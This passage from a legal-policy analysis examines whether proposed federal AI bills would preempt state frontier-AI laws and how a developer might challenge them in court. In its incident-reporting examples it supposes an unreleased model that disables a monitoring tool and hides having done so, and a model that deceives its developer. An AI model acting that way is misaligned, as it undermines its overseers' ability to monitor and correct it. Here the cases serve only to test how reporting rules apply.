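On July 23 Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the draft's frontier provisions as a separate bill with narrower preemption, H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, section 9 would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. It would preserve generally applicable laws, laws protecting minors, states' own purchasing rules, and rules for the businesses and people who deploy or use AI.

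The word "new" makes the effect on existing laws uncertain. The Foundation for American Innovation, which supports the bill, describes it as taking precedence over new state laws. If "new" means enacted after the federal act, SB 53 would stay in force. But the sponsors' summary names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of laws the clause is meant to cover. The pesticide clause and the June draft avoid this problem because they also forbid states to "continue in effect" the laws they cover. Using those words would be a safer way for Congress to displace the three existing laws.

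California might also argue that its obligations aren't new because the federal ones are similar. Bullock notes that the June draft took some of its transparency provisions almost word for word from SB 53. After *Durnell*, California's argument may not last. The FRONTIER Act would give a new Under Secretary of Commerce 180 days to set minimum requirements for frameworks, and a judge would probably compare state duties with those detailed rules instead of the general wording that state and federal law share.

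The federal and state thresholds also differ. SB 53 requires a framework from any frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million. The FRONTIER Act would require one only if the developer had also spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. A developer that met the revenue threshold but had spent only $800 million would need a framework under state law but not federal law, so it would not need one at all if section 9 displaced the state requirement.

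### Bills that keep stronger state laws

Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act so that it no longer preempts stronger state laws. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that Obernolte has not formally joined the new version, though he and Trahan are still talking. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists only the original bill's introduction and referral to two House committees.

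Two other proposals would also leave stronger state laws in place. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require federal approval before a company releases an advanced model, and would have independent organisations evaluate the models. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. Hashim and colleagues call the absence of preemption "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

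Anthropic circulated its own draft bill to lawmakers, and Politico published it on October 16. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) considers the bill much weaker than the July FRONTIER Act and argues that it could make stopping the release of a dangerous model harder than it is today. Hashim also warns that the bill could forestall stronger regulation later.

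Other bills regulate what developers build more than what they disclose. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from the office of Rep. Ted Lieu. Barrett (2026) reports in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* that a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. A developer could obey either requirement and still publish a safety framework, so these bills could preempt the state laws only through an express preemption clause.

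None of these proposals is law. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and members will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

### One incident report under each proposal

Suppose engineers at a large developer find that an unreleased model disabled a monitoring tool during ordinary coding work and hid what it had done, in a way that materially raised catastrophic risk. SB 53 requires the company to report this to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days.

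Under the June draft, California would probably no longer receive that report, because the deception happened before deployment and the duty to report it looks like regulation of development. Federal law would not require the report either, because the draft's definition of a reportable incident, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, left out models that deceive their developers. For three years, the company might not have to tell any government. If the model was already on sale, California could argue that the exception for activities after deployment preserved its rule.

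The July FRONTIER Act would close this gap by making deception reportable to the Under Secretary. A state attorney general could opt in to receive the federal reports and seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, compared with SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation. California could therefore have stronger means of enforcing the federal rule than it had for its own, even if it lost its own.

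| Proposal | Position in early December 2026 | Effect on stronger state laws | California's 15-day report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | June discussion draft; its frontier provisions became the FRONTIER Act | Three-year bar on laws specifically regulating development | Probably falls, with no federal report of deception to replace it |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | In committee | Bars "new" duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reports | Falls if the bar covers existing laws; a federal report replaces it |
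| FRONTIER Act, revised version | Trahan's bill, without Obernolte | Keeps them | Survives unless it conflicts with a specific federal rule |
| MONITOR Act | Schiff's Senate bill | Keeps them | Same |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Keeps them | Same |

If California's reporting duty remained in force alongside a federal one, the developer might have to file two reports. California could itself remove the duplication, since SB 53 lets the state accept compliance with a suitable federal reporting standard.

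### Conflicts that a savings clause might not prevent

A federal statute that preserves stronger state laws can still conflict with some of them. Suppose Congress passes a licensing law like the MONITOR Act, and the regulator approves a model together with a public statement of its risks. The approved statement leaves out the summary of risk assessments that SB 53 requires the developer to publish. If the regulator has only forbidden changes to the statement, the developer can obey both laws by publishing the summary separately. But if the regulator has forbidden any other public statement about the model's risks, the developer needs federal permission to comply with SB 53, which is enough for impossibility preemption under *Mensing*.

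Without such restrictions, a licence to release the model would not forbid anything that California requires. A favourable opinion from a private verification organisation would matter even less, because it would not be a federal order about what the developer may publish.

Secrecy is a more likely source of conflict. The SAFE AI Act proposes placing evaluators inside AI companies, where they would learn about weaknesses in unreleased models. The regulator might forbid developers to reveal those findings in case attackers used them. If an evaluator discovered the deceptive model in the earlier example, almost everything in the developer's report to California could come from a secret finding, and SB 53's redaction clause doesn't cover such reports. Federal law would then excuse the developer from reporting the protected details.

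Congress could prevent this by letting developers share protected findings with state officials who agree to keep them confidential. It could also write a savings clause that applies to the regulator's rules and orders as well as the statute. An order that blocked state reports would then exceed the regulator's power, so it would not preempt state law.

A new statute could also strengthen obstacle arguments, because it would give courts a federal balance to protect. The July FRONTIER Act would have verification organisations judge whether a very large developer's safeguards are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. If a state then banned any model with a material catastrophic risk, whatever its benefits, a developer could argue that the state had upset a balance Congress chose. In *Virginia Uranium*, by contrast, Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg found no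 such balance to upset. The developer's argument would be much weaker if Congress had expressly allowed stricter state laws, since it would then have expected states to weigh the risks differently.

### Who decides whether a state law is "more protective"?

If Congress preempts state laws except those that are "more protective" than the federal statute, a judge would decide which state laws qualify, unless Congress expressly gave that decision to someone else, such as the Commerce Department. After *Loper Bright*, the judge would not have to accept the department's view.

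Congress could also follow the Clean Air Act, which lets California set its own car emission standards if it determines that they are, taken together, at least as protective as the federal ones. California needs a waiver from the EPA, but the agency can't refuse one for being less protective unless the state's determination was arbitrary. A similar rule for AI would favour states. If the Commerce Department alone decided whether state AI laws were protective enough, the outcome would depend more on the administration, and the current one has spent a year opposing many of those laws.

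AI laws may be harder to compare than emissions standards. If the federal deadline for incident reports were 72 hours, California's 15-day deadline would be less protective, but its whistleblower rules might be stronger than the federal ones. A judge who compared the laws as a whole might uphold all of SB 53, while one who compared them clause by clause would uphold only the whistleblower rules.

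Sometimes neither the state rule nor the federal rule is clearly stricter. A state might require a company to publish a dangerous weakness so that users can protect themselves, while the federal regulator wants it kept secret until the company has fixed it. Both the state and the regulator could reasonably claim to protect the public better. Congress could avoid most of these disputes by preserving any state duty that a developer can fulfill without breaking federal law, whether or not that duty is stricter than the federal one.

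### The arguments over national uniformity

Supporters of preemption want developers to follow one set of rules. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office presented the July bill as a "uniform national standard" that would prevent a patchwork of state regulations, and he said it would give companies "clear rules of the road", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The White House's March framework calls AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security, Biometric Update reports. Kavanaugh made a similar commercial point in *Durnell*, writing that selling a product nationwide under a single label can be important to an efficient market.

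Bullock also argues for federal regulation on practical grounds. Illinois will let developers choose and pay their own auditors, and its act gives no agency explicit power to write detailed auditing rules, so he expects auditors to compete by giving developers as little trouble as possible. The Commerce Department could license auditors, set minimum standards and revoke the licences of auditors who don't meet them. He also notes that xAI complied with SB 53 by publishing a framework that describes its practices only in general terms, whereas a federal agency could demand more.

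These are good reasons to pass a federal law, but Congress could act on them without displacing state laws. A federal floor would bring the same expertise and licensed auditors. Uniformity matters less than its supporters suggest for now, because the three state laws overlap heavily and a company can usually satisfy them all by meeting the strictest. It would matter much more if a dozen states each required a different kind of audit.

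Advocates of state authority fear that Congress will trade strong laws for weak ones. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies, asked senators for a federal floor of binding safety standards and mandatory independent audits. They wrote that "Congress should not eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards". State lawmakers worried that the June draft would stop them from limiting AI's worst effects, according to Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026). Some conservatives agree, including Representative Chip Roy, a Texas Republican who called federal preemption a "non-starter".

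Bullock is more concerned about laws that states have not yet written. He considers the June draft the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but thinks it would do more harm than good as written. States have passed AI laws far more easily than Congress has, and he expects them to respond as the risks become harder to deny. The draft would bar them from doing so for three years, during which AI may change a great deal and Congress might not update its own rules in time. Jackson's dissent in *Durnell* supports the related point that the prospect of state lawsuits encourages companies to keep looking for dangers after a regulator has approved a product.

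A narrower compromise might satisfy some people on both sides. Bullock would accept a federal law that replaced state rules on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports with robust federal versions and left everything else to the states. Any such compromise would need support from both parties, as Jung (2026) argues in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*.

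Congress would also need to time any ceiling on state laws carefully. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect for 18 months. If Congress added to a similar bill a ceiling that took effect immediately, developers would have few state or federal duties on catastrophic risk in the meantime. Congress could avoid this gap by keeping each state duty in force until the federal duty that replaces it begins.

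## How would a preemption suit against a state AI law proceed?

A developer would most likely sue the state's attorney general in federal court before breaking the law, and would probably add constitutional claims that don't depend on preemption. The first lawsuit in which the Trump administration joined a company against a state AI law began this way, but neither the company nor the administration argued preemption.

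### *xAI v. Weiser*

Colorado enacted its AI Act, SB 24-205, in May 2024 to prevent "algorithmic discrimination" in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and health care. Developers had to take reasonable care to protect people from it and disclose the risks to their customers, the public and the attorney general. The act exempted uses of AI that "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". Each violation could cost $20,000. The governor signed the act with reservations, and legislators later postponed its effective date to June 30, 2026.

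Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the Grok models, sued Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser, on April 9, 2026. xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) makes six claims:

1. The duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination violates the First Amendment by forcing xAI to change what Grok says.
2. The disclosure duties violate the First Amendment by compelling xAI to speak.
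3. The act regulates business that takes place entirely outside Colorado.
4. Its burden on interstate commerce far outweighs any local benefit.
5. It is too vague to give companies fair notice of what they must do.
6. Its exemption for diversity denies people the equal protection of the laws.

The federal government joined the case on April 24, but the Justice Department (2026) made only an equal protection argument. It objected that the act required companies to prevent unintentional disparities by race and sex while allowing some discrimination in favour of diversity. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* described the government's entry into the case as the administration's first move in court to limit states' power over AI.

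xAI came closest to a preemption argument in its fourth claim, where it quoted President Donald Trump's December 2025 order on the "patchwork" of state rules. But it used the order as evidence of a burden on commerce, not as federal law that overrides Colorado's. The Department's choice has a partly procedural explanation. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 gives the United States a right to join an equal protection case that the attorney general certifies as generally important, and the judge admitted the Department on that basis the same day. To argue preemption, the Department would also have had to name a federal law that conflicted with Colorado's.

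No judge has ruled on any of these claims. On April 27 a magistrate judge approved a pause that both sides and the Department had requested, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*. xAI doesn't have to ask for a preliminary injunction until 28 days after Colorado finishes writing rules to implement the law. Weiser can't investigate or penalise violations that occur before the court decides that request, or in the 14 days afterwards.

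The pause also covers the replacement law, SB 26-189, which Colorado enacted on May 14 in the same legislative session (LawFuel, *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act*, 2026). xAI will probably have to amend its complaint because it attacks definitions in the repealed act. The state published proposed rules on August 11 and scheduled a hearing for October 26 (Mills, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, 2026). As of mid-November, the docket showed no request for an injunction. The new law could therefore take effect in January while Weiser still can't enforce it, even though no court has found it unlawful.

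There is no clear sign that anyone has sued over SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Besides the Colorado case, xAI has challenged a California law on disclosing training data and a Minnesota ban on AI tools that generate nude images of people.

### The claims that would accompany preemption

A challenge to a frontier AI law would probably include two of xAI's constitutional arguments. The first is based on the dormant Commerce Clause, a rule that judges infer from Congress's power over interstate commerce. The rule stops states from discriminating against interstate commerce or placing clearly excessive burdens on it. A developer could make this argument even if Congress had passed no law on the subject, but Congress can authorise a state law that the rule would otherwise forbid.

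xAI's complaint shows why part of this argument would be weaker against SB 53. It lists xAI, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as companies based in California, so California could answer that it is regulating companies at home. New York and Illinois couldn't say the same. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), however, the Supreme Court refused to treat a state law as invalid merely because it affects business elsewhere.

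The second argument is that a disclosure duty is compelled speech, which the First Amendment restricts. This argument also doesn't depend on a federal statute, but Congress can't authorise a violation of the First Amendment. A developer that defeated a state's disclosure duty on this ground might also defeat an identical federal duty, whereas a preemption victory would leave federal rules in place.

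Courts apply a lenient test to some commercial disclosures that are "purely factual and uncontroversial". *Judge dismisses lawsuit by Elon Musk's X challenging New York hate speech* (Stempel, 2026) reports that a federal judge in Manhattan relied on that idea in August 2026 when he dismissed the social media company's suit against a New York law on disclosing content moderation policies. xAI, which argues that the lenient test covers only misleading advertising, has appealed to the Ninth Circuit after failing to block California's training-data law, so that court may soon address the issue. Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports that the state defended the law by arguing that it serves an important interest in transparency. A ruling for xAI would threaten SB 53 more directly than anything in the Colorado case.

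### Who may sue

The Supreme Court held in *Armstrong v. Exceptional Child Center* (2015) that the Supremacy Clause doesn't itself give anyone a right to sue. Care providers in that case argued that Idaho paid them less than federal Medicaid law required. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for a majority of five that the clause tells judges which law to apply when state and federal law conflict. Judges' power to stop state officials from enforcing an invalid law comes from their traditional authority to issue injunctions, and Congress can limit that authority. The Court held that Congress had limited it for this Medicaid requirement, leaving federal officials to enforce the requirement by withholding money.

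*Armstrong* wouldn't usually stop a developer from suing, because Scalia accepted that a company may seek an injunction if it claims that federal law protects it from state regulation. A developer would be trying to keep California from enforcing its law against it, whereas the providers in *Armstrong* wanted to make Idaho follow a federal funding rule.

A developer would sue a state official rather than the state. States are generally immune from private lawsuits in federal court, but *Ex parte Young* (1908) lets a company sue the official who would enforce an unconstitutional law. xAI named Attorney General Weiser because only he could enforce the Colorado act. Under the three frontier laws, the attorney general is also the official who sues for civil penalties. The remedy covers only future enforcement, so a developer couldn't recover what it had already spent on compliance or paid in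 penalties.

The company can sue without first breaking the law, but it needs a credible fear of enforcement. That is easy to show when the statute plainly covers the company and the attorney general hasn't promised not to enforce it against the company.

The United States can sue a state directly, as it did in *Arizona v. United States*, because states have no immunity from suits by the federal government. The Justice Department could therefore bring a preemption case against SB 53 even if every developer preferred to comply. If a developer sued first, the Department would have to either persuade the judge to let it join or file its own suit, because the civil rights statute that let it join the Colorado case wouldn't cover a preemption claim.

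A developer could instead withhold a report and raise preemption as a defence when the attorney general sought a penalty, as the drug makers in *Wyeth* and *Mensing* did when they were sued. The developer wouldn't have to show that it had a right to sue, but it would risk a penalty of up to $1 million in California. It would also usually have to argue preemption in state court, because a federal defence alone doesn't let a defendant move a lawsuit to federal court. Once the state had begun the penalty case, a federal judge would probably refuse to interrupt it, so a developer that wants a federal judge to decide the question has good reason to sue before the state does.

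### Attacking the whole law or one use of it

A facial challenge asks a court to stop the state from enforcing a law against anyone, while an as-applied challenge asks only for protection in particular circumstances. Outside free speech cases, a facial challenger must normally show that the law has no valid applications, which is very hard to do with a conflict argument.

The Ninth Circuit applied that standard to preemption in *Puente Arizona v. Arpaio* (2016). The plaintiffs argued that federal immigration law preempted two Arizona laws against using a false identity to get work. The court rejected the facial challenge because Arizona could also apply the laws to US citizens without conflicting with federal immigration law. A facial challenge to SB 53 would face the same difficulty. Even if federal secrecy law prevents a developer from reporting some incidents, it does not cover most of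 them.

Field preemption and a broad express preemption clause suit facial challenges better than conflict preemption does, because they can displace a state duty regardless of the facts. This is one reason a new federal statute would threaten state frontier AI laws far more than any conflict a developer could point to today.

### Getting an early injunction

Litigation can take years, so a developer would ask for a preliminary injunction. Under *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the developer must show that it will probably win, that it will probably suffer irreparable harm without the injunction, that the balance of hardships favours it, and that an injunction serves the public interest.

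xAI failed this test in Minnesota before the judge even considered whether it was likely to win. Minnesota had banned AI "nudification" tools, with penalties of $500,000 per violation, from August 1, 2026. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, an entry in a litigation tracker, records that xAI sued on July 27, nearly three months after the law was signed, and asked for emergency relief two days later. The judge refused because the delay suggested that "harm is not immediate". In September he denied a preliminary injunction as well, finding no irreparable harm and holding that the balance of harms and the public interest strongly favoured the state. xAI appealed.

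The harm from that technology probably made the state's side of the balance unusually strong, but the point about delay applies to any law. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and a developer that has complied all year would struggle to show urgency. A challenge to the RAISE Act filed in the last days of December would involve a delay similar to xAI's in Minnesota, because New York's governor signed the final version in March.

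A developer would have a better argument about harm if the law made it reveal something confidential, since no later ruling can make published information secret again. The cost of compliance is weaker evidence. Some courts count it as irreparable harm because a developer generally can't recover the money from the state, but others treat ordinary compliance costs as part of doing business.

### A challenge to one incident report

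The strongest conflict between current federal law and a state frontier AI law involves a network whose existence is classified. Suppose a model deceives its developer on such a network in March 2027, and the RAISE Act requires the developer to send New York a report that would reveal the network.

The developer sues New York's attorney general in federal court and asks for a temporary restraining order, which a judge can issue within hours. It files the sensitive facts under seal. It asks the court to strike down the act's whole incident-reporting section and, more narrowly, to stop the state from penalising it for withholding this report.

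The judge would first decide whether New York law requires the report, because without a state duty there can be no conflict. The act's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity, and the developer could argue that this exempts the incident. We assume the judge would disagree, since a model deceiving its own developer isn't obviously a government activity.

The broader request fails because the section has many valid applications. Developers can report most incidents on commercial systems without breaking any federal law.

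The narrower request should succeed. The developer can't obey both laws, and it hasn't delayed, because the incident has only just happened. New York would struggle to claim much harm from not receiving a report that nobody may lawfully send. The state's best response might be to promise not to seek a penalty while the network stays secret, which could end the case without a ruling on preemption.

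If the case did reach a final judgment, the order would probably bar the attorney general from penalising this developer for withholding details of this incident while they remain classified. The judge might extend the order to later incidents on the same network. The developer would still have to report incidents on its other systems, publish its safety framework and file its disclosure statement. If the government declassified the network, the developer would lose its excuse for not reporting.

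Other developers wouldn't automatically benefit. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held that federal judges generally can't issue injunctions broader than the plaintiffs need for complete relief. xAI asked the Colorado court to protect only xAI. Another contractor on the secret network could cite the first ruling, but a trial judge's decision doesn't bind other judges. A suit by the United States might produce a broader order, because the government could argue that enforcement against any of its contractors would expose the secret.

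The judge could leave the RAISE Act's text intact. In *Ayotte v. Planned Parenthood* (2006), the Supreme Court explained that when only some applications of a law are unconstitutional, judges should normally block those and leave the rest in force. The act's severability clause would matter only if the judge invalidated the whole reporting section.

That could happen if Congress made developers report AI incidents to one federal agency and forbade them to tell anyone else. Every incident report to New York would then break federal law, and the facial challenge would succeed. The judge would apply state law to decide whether the rest of the act survived. A developer can write and publish a safety framework whether or not it reports incidents to the state, so the severability clause would almost certainly keep the framework duty in force. The duty to send the state regular summaries of risks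 from internal use would be less certain to survive, because that would depend on how broadly Congress had defined an incident.
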